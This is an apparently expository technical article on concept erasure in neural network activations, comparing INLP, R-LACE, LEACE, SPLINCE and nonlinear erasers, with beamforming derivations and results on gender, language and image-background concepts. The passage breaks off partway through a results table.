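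The experimenter's plots showed that the classifier's direction separated the classes cleanly, while along the R-LACE direction the activations differed by a large amount. The experimenter found the explanation in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), which analyses support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. When a boundary separates the classes perfectly, only the points on the outside of each class determine its direction. Removing that direction by projection guarantees that any later linear classifier makes at least one error, but possibly no more, because the many interior points don't affect the direction, though they do affect the average.

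They repeated the GloVe gender tests with a single projection along the difference between class averages. This reduced a two-way classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. The single projection also disturbed the vectors less. For 40 random words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, compared with 43 for INLP.

After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarities between word vectors matched human judgements better, mostly because the vectors had fewer dimensions, not because INLP had removed subtler traces of gender. INLP raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached 0.478 by following their one projection with 34 random ones, and random projections alone gave 0.447.

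This account and the beamforming algebra both describe choosing a direction that separates the classes well, which need not be the direction in which they differ most. A support vector machine finds a wide gap between the classes, and Fisher's formula finds a direction with little scatter relative to the difference in averages. The algebra is more general because it also covers classes that overlap and so have no gap.

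The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than about probes. The experimenter measured bias between "he" and "she" on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.87 before any edit, 0.82 after removing the classifier's direction and 0.73 after removing the R-LACE direction. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo, the R-LACE direction affected the model's abilities on all topics, so it can't have been purely a gender direction. The need for many probe directions isn't good evidence that gender occupies many dimensions, but it doesn't follow that one direction holds all of it.

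### Probes that use correlated features

The interference discussed so far has been unrelated to the concept, but a probe can also use features that are correlated with it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe that maximises the gap between classes can do this even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy.

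For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes gender and the second profession, with women at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The gender coordinate alone separates the classes, with every point at least 1 from the boundary. Tilting the probe to (1, 1)/√2 increases that minimum distance to 1.41, so a support vector machine gives both coordinates equal weight. It uses profession because profession agrees with gender at the points nearest the original boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), even though profession and gender are uncorrelated over all four points.

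Projecting along the tilted direction sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which erases a difference in profession. It sends (3, −1) to (2, −2), where gender is still present. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activations.

They tested this with "clean" classifiers, trained on examples that all shared one value of the concept so that they could not learn to use it. An ideal removal would not affect such a classifier. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced the clean classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this drop in accuracy that the classifier had used the concept. Stopping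 INLP early did not reliably help. On synthetic data with a strong correlation, a classifier that had ignored the concept depended on it more after some rounds than before, because the projection had mixed the features.

Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and R-LACE papers, replied to this criticism in an online discussion of the GPT-2 puzzle. He agreed that the methods rely on correlations and that one can construct cases where INLP finds the wrong subspace, but said that they are effective in practice and that researchers can test how robust a subspace is. He also argued that the criticism doesn't explain the puzzle, since INLP needs many dimensions even on its own training data. He seems right about the puzzle, because the running example leaves a residue even though its interference is unrelated to sentiment. But the criticism still matters for what those dimensions contain, since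 each extra round may remove something the model needs for another purpose, and the clean classifiers show that the damage can be severe.

### Language identity after projection

The clearest recent comparison of frozen and refitted probes is in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the concept is the language of a text. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt for 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset in eleven languages, and looked for the directions that distinguish the languages. One method used the average activation for each language, and another used the differences among translations of the same problem. They then removed these directions from activations on MGSM, a separate set of 250 school problems in the same languages, and trained probes to identify the language.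 They always tested on problems that were not in the probe's training data in any language.

They also removed the same number of directions chosen without language labels, either those along which activations vary most or random ones. The table gives the accuracy after removing ten directions at one middle layer. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

| Model | Frozen probe, language averages removed | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed | Frozen probe, random directions removed | Refitted probe, any of these |
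|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 34% | 29% | 100% | 100% |

Refitted probes stayed above 99.7% accuracy in every setting, even with up to 100 directions removed. A researcher with only frozen probes and a random control would wrongly conclude that the language averages had captured most of the language information in three of the models. A frozen probe can also fail after the removal of directions that nobody chose for their connection to language, as the high-variance control shows. Removing more directions doesn't always lower a frozen probe's accuracy further. For R1-Distill, it was 92.5% after ten translation directions were removed and 99.5% after 100.

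Removing the ten mean-difference directions makes the eleven language averages equal on MATH, because ten directions are enough to contain every difference among them. But the probes used activations from MGSM, where the averages can differ in other directions. That is probably why language stayed readable, though Punglia and colleagues did not isolate the effect of changing datasets. A direction fitted on one collection of texts may not erase the concept from another, so these results don't necessarily contradict the idea that removing mean differences works better than removing probe directions.

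A model can also encode a text's language in directions that account for very little of the variance, where a refitted probe can find it easily. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) split activations into the principal directions that account for 98% of the variance and the remainder. In the middle layers of several model families, including Qwen3, probes limited to the principal directions did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in, while probes on the remainder reached at least 99% accuracy. Two other families, OPT and XGLM, didn't show this pattern, so this explanation won't fit every model.

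Punglia and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5 while it solved the MGSM problems, weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it in later ones. The most accurate setting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of responses in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The edit only rescaled the component, so it was invertible at each layer. A probe refitted there could in principle have read the language as well as before, even though the model answered in the wrong language about a fifth of the time.

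## Which direction must be removed so that no linear probe can read the concept?

Removing a probe's own direction fails because part of the difference between the class means survives. Removing the whole difference prevents every linear probe trained in the usual way from reading the concept, and it requires subtracting along the direction of that difference. The erasers mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all subtract along this direction and differ only in how they measure the amount to subtract.

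### Equal averages

Let z be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, and training chooses w and b to minimise an average loss that penalises scores that disagree with z. Logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines all use convex losses, for which the loss at an average of several scores is never greater than the average of their losses. Activations linearly guard the concept if, under every convex loss, no linear probe does better than the best constant score.

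*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. Suppose the two classes of a yes-or-no concept have equal averages. A linear probe's average score within a class is w·(class average) + b, so it is the same for both classes. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss within each class is at least the loss at that score. Always guessing that score therefore does at least as well as the probe.

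Now suppose the averages differ by δ, and let p be the share of positive reviews. The logistic loss for a score s is log(1 + eˢ) − zs, and the best constant guess is log(p/(1 − p)). At that guess, the loss changes at the rate p − z as the score rises. Adding ε(δ·x) to the score, for a small positive ε, therefore changes the average loss at the rate

E[(p − z)(δ·x)] = −Cov(z, δ·x) = −p(1 − p)‖δ‖²

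This is negative, so the new probe beats the constant guess. With enough data, logistic regression can use any remaining difference between the averages, however small.

The covariance between x and z is p(1 − p)δ, so equal averages also mean that no coordinate of x, and no weighted sum of coordinates, is correlated with the label.

The guarantee has a small gap because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, with three quarters of the positive reviews at −1 and the rest at 3, and three quarters of the negative ones at 1 and the rest at −3. Both averages are zero, yet labelling everything below zero as positive is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its loss is lowest at w = 0. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking. When the averages are equal, a linear score can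 still help rank positive examples above negative ones, but a probe trained to the optimum of a strictly convex loss gives every example the same score. Someone who searched directly for a good threshold could still beat chance, and a nonlinear probe may be able to use other differences between the classes.

### The direction to subtract

An edit that removes one direction can read along one vector, v, and subtract along another, u:

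x′ = x − u (v·x)/(v·u)

Dividing by v·u makes v·x′ zero, so applying the edit twice has the same effect as applying it once. The edit is an orthogonal projection if u and v are parallel and an oblique projection otherwise. It changes the mean difference to

δ′ = δ − u (v·δ)/(v·u)

If δ′ is zero, then δ is a multiple of u, so u must point along the mean difference. Conversely, if u = δ, the two terms cancel for every v that is not perpendicular to δ. A single-direction edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when it subtracts along δ, and almost any reading direction v works. The similar condition in *LEACE* for edits that remove more dimensions is that the matrix multiplying x must map every difference between class means to zero.

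So the mistake in deleting a probe's direction was to subtract along w. Reading along w is the best choice. In an online discussion, Ravfogel made the related observation that projecting all the activations onto w preserves a classifier's accuracy exactly, because w is the only direction the classifier uses.

In practice, erasers measure the deviation from the overall average μ, so that the edit leaves that average where it was:

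x′ = x − δ v·(x − μ)/(v·δ)

In the running example, μ is zero and δ is (2, 0), so any such edit leaves the second coordinate unchanged and replaces the first with a multiple of the second. The mean squared change is the average of ‖x′ − x‖² over all reviews.

| Reading direction v | Edited activation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| (1, −0.8), the filter | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 1.36 |
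| (1, 1) | (−x₂, x₂) | 4.6 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−10x₂, x₂) | 118 |

All four edits make the class averages equal, so no linear probe can read sentiment after any of them. The last edit reads along a direction almost perpendicular to the difference between the averages, so it picks up very little sentiment. To cancel that difference, it has to multiply its reading, which is mostly interference, by a large number.

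### LEACE as a beamformer

The edit in the first row is mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues used on the GloVe word vectors. The edit in the second row is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change.

For a yes-or-no concept, this result follows from the beamformer's own optimisation problem. Any affine edit that preserves the overall average has the form x − A(x − μ) for some matrix A, and it makes the class averages equal when Aδ = δ. Let aᵢ be row i of A. The condition on that row is aᵢ·δ = δᵢ, where δᵢ is coordinate i of the mean difference. The edit changes coordinate i by aᵢ·(x − μ), whose mean square is aᵢᵀΣaᵢ, with Σ again the covariance of the activations. The best row is therefore the one with the least output power among those with a fixed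 gain on δ. A beamformer solves the same problem with a gain of 1, so the solution is δᵢ times the beamformer, and the rows together give

x′ = x − δŝ, with ŝ = w·(x − μ) and w = Σ⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE uses the beamformer to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that much of the concept's pattern from the activation. As with any beamformer, w is the same whether it is computed from the within-class covariance C or from Σ.

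One of the two proofs in *LEACE* also treats each row as a separate problem, though without reference to beamforming. The choice of distance therefore doesn't matter. The edit minimizes the change in every coordinate at once, so weighting some coordinates more heavily would give the same eraser. Letting the overall average move would only increase the change.

The sensor model shows what the 1.36 in the table consists of. If x − μ = δs + n, then the beamformer's output is s + w·n, and the edited activation is

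x′ = μ + n − δ(w·n)

The edit removes the sentiment part δs and also δ(w·n), the interference that passes through the filter. In the running example, the mean square is 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the sentiment part and 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 for the interference. Mean projection removes the same sentiment part, but its filter lets through more interference, with a mean square of 4 × 0.25 = 1. A better filter reduces the unintended change to the activations without affecting how well the edit hides sentiment.

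Someone who knows the label of every review can avoid the collateral damage by subtracting δ(z − p), where z is the label. *LEACE* proves that this "oracle" version makes the smallest mean squared change of any edit that stops linear probes from reading the label. In the running example, that change is 1. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on LEACE, later derived a version for when the labels are unknown but the edit need not be affine. It replaces the linear estimate of sentiment with a rescaled version of the probability that the review is positive, given its activation. In the running example, its mean squared change is about 1.17. Real activations have so many dimensions that this probability is hard to estimate, so the affine version is usually more practical. EleutherAI also warns that the oracle version can add information about the label that a nonlinear probe could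 use.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, all the class averages have to coincide. The general LEACE formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W = Σ^(−½) whitens the activations and W⁺ undoes the whitening. (If some directions have no variance, both are pseudoinverses, which map those directions to zero.) The matrix P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by W(μⱼ − μ), where μⱼ is the average of class j. The edit centres and whitens the activation, projects it onto that space, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation. The projection can be orthogonal in whitened coordinates because filters and patterns are parallel there, but it becomes oblique once the whitening is undone.

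With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions, because the average of the class means, weighted by class size, is the overall mean μ. When *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

The several-class formula also has a counterpart in beamforming. Let Δ be a matrix whose columns are k − 1 independent mean differences. Then LEACE can be rewritten as

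x′ = x − Δ(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)⁻¹ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Each row of (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)⁻¹ΔᵀΣ⁻¹ is a filter that passes one mean difference with a gain of 1 and blocks the others. Engineers call this a linearly constrained minimum-variance (LCMV) beamformer. *A Low-Cost Robust Distributed Linearly Constrained Beamformer for Wireless Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) describes the usual version, which has a gain of 1 on the wanted source and 0 on each interfering source. Multi-class LEACE uses one such filter for each column of Δ and subtracts the filter's output along that column.

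For a numeric concept, such as a date, Cov(x, z) replaces the mean difference. The guarantee then holds only for least-squares regression.

### When mean projection does as well

An informal test on Llama-2-7b-chat suggested that the simpler method, removing the mean difference, may be enough. The experimenters used the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios labelled by which of the two is more pleasant. They found several candidate directions with half of about 13,700 training examples, removed each in turn, and trained a new linear classifier on the other half. The direction from logistic regression classified best, with an accuracy of about 83%, but removing it made no visible difference to the new classifier. Removing the mean difference lowered the new classifier's accuracy substantially, about as much as LEACE did. Accuracy stayed above 50% after both because the class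 averages differed slightly between the two halves of the data. When the experimenters instead trained the new classifier on the examples they had used for the removal, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

The tie is less surprising given that LEACE and mean projection both change an activation only by a multiple of δ. Mean projection removes whatever multiple of δ LEACE leaves, so applying it to LEACE's output gives the same result as applying it to the original activation. The same is true in the other order. Anyone with one eraser's output can therefore compute the other's exactly, so the two outputs contain the same information. In the running example, both contain only x₂.

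A probe refitted without a penalty on its weights must then make the same predictions whichever eraser was used. If both erasers used the same examples, their results on the Utility test could have differed only because of details such as the classifier's penalty. The test is good evidence that subtracting along the mean difference hides the concept from linear classifiers, but it couldn't show which reading direction is better.

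The reading direction matters for anything that isn't refitted after the edit, including the model's own later layers. Those layers were trained on the original activations, so a larger change is more likely to disrupt them. *LEACE* reports evidence of this from experiments that erased part-of-speech information at every layer, where an orthogonal eraser called SAL harmed next-word prediction considerably more than LEACE did. SAL is the same as mean projection when there are two classes. The comparison is imperfect because SAL also measures from zero instead of the average activation.

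How far apart the two erasers are depends on the covariance. The change made by mean projection, divided by the change made by LEACE, is

(δᵀΣδ)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)/(δᵀδ)²

When δ lies along a principal axis of the activations, the ratio is 1 and the two erasers are identical. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this for the special case of uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. When δ does not lie along a principal axis, LEACE makes a smaller change. In the running example, the ratio is 1.47.

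The ratio of mean projection's mean squared change to LEACE's can be much larger when the variance is uneven. Suppose the mean difference has equal components along two principal axes, with variances of 100 and 1. Mean projection reads mainly from the first axis, where the concept is hard to distinguish from other variation, and its mean squared change is 50.5. LEACE reads almost entirely from the second, where the concept is easier to detect, and its change is 1.98. In many language models, a few axes have far more variance than the rest, so a researcher who wants to keep the model working has reason to compute the ratio before choosing mean projection. This requires only an estimate of Σ.

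A practical disadvantage of LEACE is that its oblique projection can make an activation longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the running example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1). In early experiments that applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. Averaging the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one fixed this, with just enough weight on the orthogonal one to keep the total variance from rising. Any such average still maps the mean difference to zero, so it also achieves linear guardedness, and its mean squared change is no larger than that of the orthogonal projection.

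### Searching for the direction

Before the equal-means theorem, researchers looked for the erasing direction by trial. R-LACE alternates between updating the probe's weights for several small steps to reduce its loss on the projected activations and updating the projection for several steps to increase that loss. Projections that remove a fixed number of dimensions are hard to search over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes the solution, which is to search over all such averages, a set called the Fantope. Ravfogel and colleagues then convert the result into a projection by computing its principal axes and deleting the required number of them.

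R-LACE considers only orthogonal projections. For a yes-or-no concept, the theorem shows that mean projection is the only orthogonal projection that stops every linear probe from reading the concept by removing a single dimension. A successful R-LACE run that removes one direction should therefore end close to the mean difference, which is the assumption used in the explanation of the GPT-2 puzzle.

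*LEACE* compared the methods on the BERT biographies, the dataset on which R-LACE had beaten INLP. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but LEACE was about 100 times faster because it needs only averages and covariances.

The experiment also measured the effect on a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original activations to 77.3% after gender erasure. To measure bias, the researchers compared the classifier's accuracy on the women and the men who had each profession. The root mean square of the difference across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between this difference and the share of women in the profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

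Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, most of the way back to its original value. The theorem allows this because linear guardedness makes a score's average over all women equal its average over all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within a single profession. A refitted classifier can therefore have equal overall averages and still treat male and female nurses differently.

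### SPLINCE and nulls

An eraser fitted without profession labels may also remove information that helps to predict professions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* with SPLINCE, an eraser that achieves linear guardedness while leaving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged. They prove that SPLINCE is the unique edit that does both with the least distortion.

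For a yes-or-no concept, the row-by-row argument for LEACE carries over with one more constraint. Let τ = Cov(x, y) be the covariance of the activations with the task label y. The edit x − A(x − μ) preserves it if Aτ = 0, so each row of A must also satisfy aᵢ·τ = 0. The solution is

x′ = x − δ v·(x − μ)

where v minimises vᵀΣv subject to v·δ = 1 and v·τ = 0. This v is an LCMV beamformer with a gain of 1 on the concept's pattern and a null on the task's. Its output contains no trace of τ, so subtracting that output leaves the task's covariance alone. As with LEACE, the within-class covariance gives the same v as Σ, an equivalence that *Distributionally Robust Linearly Constrained Minimum Variance Beamforming Under Steering-Vector Mismatch* (2026) notes for LCMV beamformers.

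Suppose the task in the running example is to predict a review's length, which has the same covariance with both coordinates, so τ points along (1, 1). The two constraints give v = (0.5, −0.5), and SPLINCE turns x into (x₂, x₂). This leaves the covariance with length unchanged. LEACE would turn it to point along (0.8, 1). Mean projection would turn it to point along (0, 1), so a length predictor could no longer use the first coordinate. The mean squared change is 1.40 for SPLINCE, slightly more than the 1.36 for LEACE.

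The edit changes activations much more when the two patterns are nearly parallel. If τ points along (1, 0.1), v has to be (0.5, −5). SPLINCE then produces (10x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 86. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that a linear edit that deletes one direction and exactly preserves another must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. Here the factor is about 10. If the directions are parallel, no such edit exists. Beamforming has the same trade-off. *A Low-Cost Robust Distributed Linearly Constrained Beamformer for Wireless Acoustic Sensor Networks* warns that additional nulls can increase the noise in the output.

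Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed other erasers on Bias in Bios and WinoBias, removing the protected attribute with little damage to the main task. Bias in Bios is the collection of biographies used in the BERT experiments, and WinoBias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about occupations when it interprets pronouns.

These gains can't come from SPLINCE preserving more information than LEACE. Both change the activation only by a multiple of δ, so each one's output can be computed from the other's. He and colleagues note that linear models refitted without a penalty therefore make identical predictions after either eraser. SPLINCE's extra constraint doesn't help in that case, but it can help when the task classifier isn't retrained after the edit, or when a penalty on its weights discourages it from using information that the edit has weakened.

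Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to reduce the overlap between concept and task before erasing the concept. They measure the overlap by how much worse a probe predicts the task after LEACE removes the concept, and train a transformation of the activations to shrink this drop. Applying existing erasers to the transformed activations instead of the original ones raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, by 21.89 points on average, with about the same leakage of the concept.

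When concept and task are correlated in the data, linear guardedness makes any linear score that predicts the task differ by concept among examples with the same task label. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A score for predicting profession averages one point higher for nurses than for surgeons, for women and men alike. If gender had no other effect on the score, women would average 0.6 points more than men because more of them are nurses. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so within each profession women must average 0.6 points less than men. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then use the score to help guess their gender.

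He and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the task and the concept are associated, any linear score computed from guarded activations that separates the task classes on average also differs, on average, between the concept groups within a task class. This applies to SPLINCE too, because it is designed to preserve the task signal.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to the mean differences within each task class. It hides information about the concept beyond what can be inferred from the task label, but does not ensure linear guardedness over the whole population. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others. TC-LEACE recovered most of the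 task performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and leaked about as much information about the tube as LEACE did within the two diagnostic groups.

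## What can a nonlinear probe still recover after linear erasure?

Linear erasers such as LEACE make the class averages equal and leave every other difference between the classes in place. In the sensor model, LEACE's output depends only on the interference n. If n has the same distribution in both classes, so does the output, and even a nonlinear probe cannot recover the concept. In the running example, sentiment shifts the activations by (2, 0) and changes nothing else, so one linear edit removes it completely.

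In a real model, a concept may also change how the rest of the activation varies. Negative reviews might cover more topics than positive ones, or mention acting and plot together more often. A linear eraser doesn't remove these differences, so a nonlinear probe can use them.

### Differences in spread

Suppose the one coordinate left after erasure is Gaussian with mean 0 in both classes, but has a standard deviation of 1 for positive reviews and 2 for negative ones. A linear probe trained with squared or logistic loss can do no better than give every review the same score. But a review far from zero is more likely to be negative, and a nonlinear probe can use that. The two density curves cross where x² = (8/3) ln 2, or |x| ≈ 1.36. A probe that labels reviews beyond that distance negative and the rest positive correctly classifies 83% of the positive reviews and 50% of the negative ones, or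 about 66% overall.

Researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In this example, x has an AUROC of 0.5 because both classes are symmetric about zero, while |x| has an AUROC of 0.70. When the class distributions are skewed, a linear score can exceed 0.5 even if the class averages are equal. This happens with the two classes in the previous section, which a single threshold separated with 75% accuracy and which have an AUROC of 0.56. A linear probe with an AUROC slightly above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the averages still differ.

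Classes can also differ in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.8 for positive reviews and −0.8 for negative ones. Neither coordinate alone carries information about sentiment, but the sign of their product predicts it correctly about 80% of the time. Many networks could compute something similar in their next layer using ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four such units are enough to compute |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which has the same sign as x₁x₂. Its average is about 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, so a linear probe one layer later could recover sentiment.

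### Background erasure in an image model

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, found this kind of recovery using Waterbirds, a collection of images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The researchers built a training set of 2,066 images in which the background always matched the bird, so a classifier could succeed using the background alone. They trained DINOv2, a vision transformer, with an eraser at its ninth block that hid the background, then checked which probes could still detect it.

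They distinguish five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original probe stays fixed.

| Level | What reads the concept | Background AUROC after LEACE at block 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction | 0.44 |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | 0.59 |
| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | Above 0.98 |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Linear probes recover within two layers |
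| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Not reported |

LEACE made the averages of the two classes equal, but their covariances still had different orientations, as in the correlation example. A nonlinear probe reached 0.84 from just the two leading principal components, even though the background looked nearly gone at level 2. Orthogonal projection and INLP left the same kind of gap at this block, but at the last layer the nonlinear probe failed along with the original direction.

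The network was learning while the eraser was in place, so it could have adapted to the erasure. The Goodfire researchers tested this by training a small artificial network behind a linear projection that they refitted every few steps. When they refitted it at least every ten steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variance of the erased feature, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network still used the feature, since its accuracy just after a fresh erasure was 0.80, compared with a ceiling of 0.806 for any model and 0.652 for a model without that feature. It had stored the feature roughly as a product with other features. When the refits were at least 20 steps apart, the network instead rebuilt an ordinary linear representation between them.

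These results come from a single run of a toy model, but the explanation doesn't depend much on training. Any ReLU layer that mixes two features produces such products. In untrained copies of the network, a nonlinear probe still explained 94–95% of the feature's variance after linear erasure. Training made the product larger, and the next block learned to use it. A frozen language model therefore probably contains similar traces, but its later layers may or may not use them.

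### Edits that use the true label

Oracle LEACE, which subtracts δ(z − p) using each example's true label z, can make the concept easier for a nonlinear probe to read than it was before the edit. Suppose there are equally many positive and negative reviews, and each activation has a single coordinate, which is 1 for 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and 0 for the rest. The best probe is then right 60% of the time. The edit subtracts 0.1 from every positive review and adds 0.1 to every negative one, so both classes have the same mean, 0.5, as linear guardedness requires. But the positive reviews are now all at −0.1 or 0.9 and the negative ones at 0.1 or 1.1, so a nonlinear probe can classify every review correctly.

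The edit has added information about the label to the activation. Ordinary LEACE can't do this, by the data processing inequality, because it computes its output from the activation alone. In this example, ordinary LEACE would replace every activation with 0.5.

EleutherAI saw the same effect in preliminary experiments on real activations, which aren't limited to two values. Deep networks trained from scratch on activations edited by oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original activations. EleutherAI therefore recommends ordinary LEACE for anyone training a deep network on the edited activations. It suspects that the oracle version is most useful inside a frozen model, which can't learn what the artefacts mean.

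### Erasers that go beyond the averages

After matching the averages, a natural next step is to match the covariances. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses a method called CovMatch as a preparatory step. CovMatch subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's, finds the two directions in which they differ most, and removes those directions from the activations. In the correlation example, those directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so nothing would be left. With hundreds of coordinates, removing two more dimensions does less damage, but differences in other directions remain.

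*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection to match the whole distribution of activations across classes. During training, it compares how similar activations are within a class and between classes, measuring similarity with a Gaussian function that decreases with distance. The resulting measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A version that first removes the directions found by LEACE works better, because the basic version handles strong linear signals poorly.

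Before the edit, a nonlinear probe could identify gender in the BERT biographies with 99.4% accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 50 dimensions, this fell to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. In the earlier LEACE experiment, which hid gender only from linear probes, profession accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

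Much of this damage may come from using a projection, which can only keep or delete a direction. In the example with two spreads, a projection has to delete the whole coordinate, even though only its size reveals the class and its sign is unrelated to sentiment. A nonlinear eraser could keep the sign. On tweets, where the concept was the writer's race as inferred from dialect, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, did better than their projection, LEOPARD. LEOPARD reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. With FaRM and KRaM, the corresponding accuracies were 53.7% and 73.9%. But both did worse than LEOPARD on the biographies, so a nonlinear edit doesn't always preserve more.

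Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, also use a nonlinear edit. They explain that older kernel methods map each activation to a long list of nonlinear features and apply a linear eraser to that list. This stops probes that are linear in those features, but a probe that combines the features nonlinearly can still recover the concept.

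Obliviator instead trains a small network to make the edited activations statistically independent of the concept. It minimises the sum of squared covariances between smooth functions of the edited activation and smooth functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, this sum is zero only if the two are independent. Training also rewards dependence on the original activation and, if available, on labels for a task. After each round, the method selects functions of the edited activation that retain this information but have no covariance with the concept, and the next round starts from them.

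Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator until the best of several nonlinear probes was close to chance. In their tests with BERT, probing still scored 8 to 14 points above chance after erasure with the strongest competing method. Obliviator's effect on task accuracy depended on the data and the model. With task labels, it erased race from tweets with little loss of accuracy at predicting sentiment. Erasing gender from the biographies reduced task accuracy more, although the loss was mild with activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model and profession labels.

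MANCE starts from a different worry, which is that a nonlinear edit can push an activation somewhere no ordinary text would put it and damage other concepts on the way. It repeats the following steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and retrain it every eight rounds.
2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the probe's output, the direction in which that output changes fastest.
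3. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, and give more weight to the directions with more variation.
5. Remove part of the activation's component along the result, moving it no further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

Step 4 resembles the conversion from a filter to a pattern. A gradient is a filter that applies near one activation, and multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives its pattern. MANCE multiplies the gradient by the square root of the neighbours' covariance, up to scale, restricted to its leading directions. This takes the gradient part of the way from the direction used to read the concept to the direction along which the activations move. Avitan and colleagues justify the step by its effect on other concepts and don't make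 this comparison.

They tested the method in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired one of 13 language models with one of three concepts, and 80 used image embeddings of faces. After each edit they trained a new nonlinear probe and defined leakage as how far its accuracy exceeded that of a constant guess. They measured damage as the loss of accuracy on another concept, such as profession when the target was gender, and compared methods at fixed limits on that damage. The table gives results for the language models. MANCE++ is MANCE preceded by LEACE and CovMatch, and IGBP moves activations towards a nonlinear probe's decision boundary. "At chance" counts the settings where the new probe's accuracy was within half a point of a constant guess's, out of those where the method stayed within the damage limit.

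| Method | Leakage, damage up to 1 point | At chance | Leakage, damage up to 3 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
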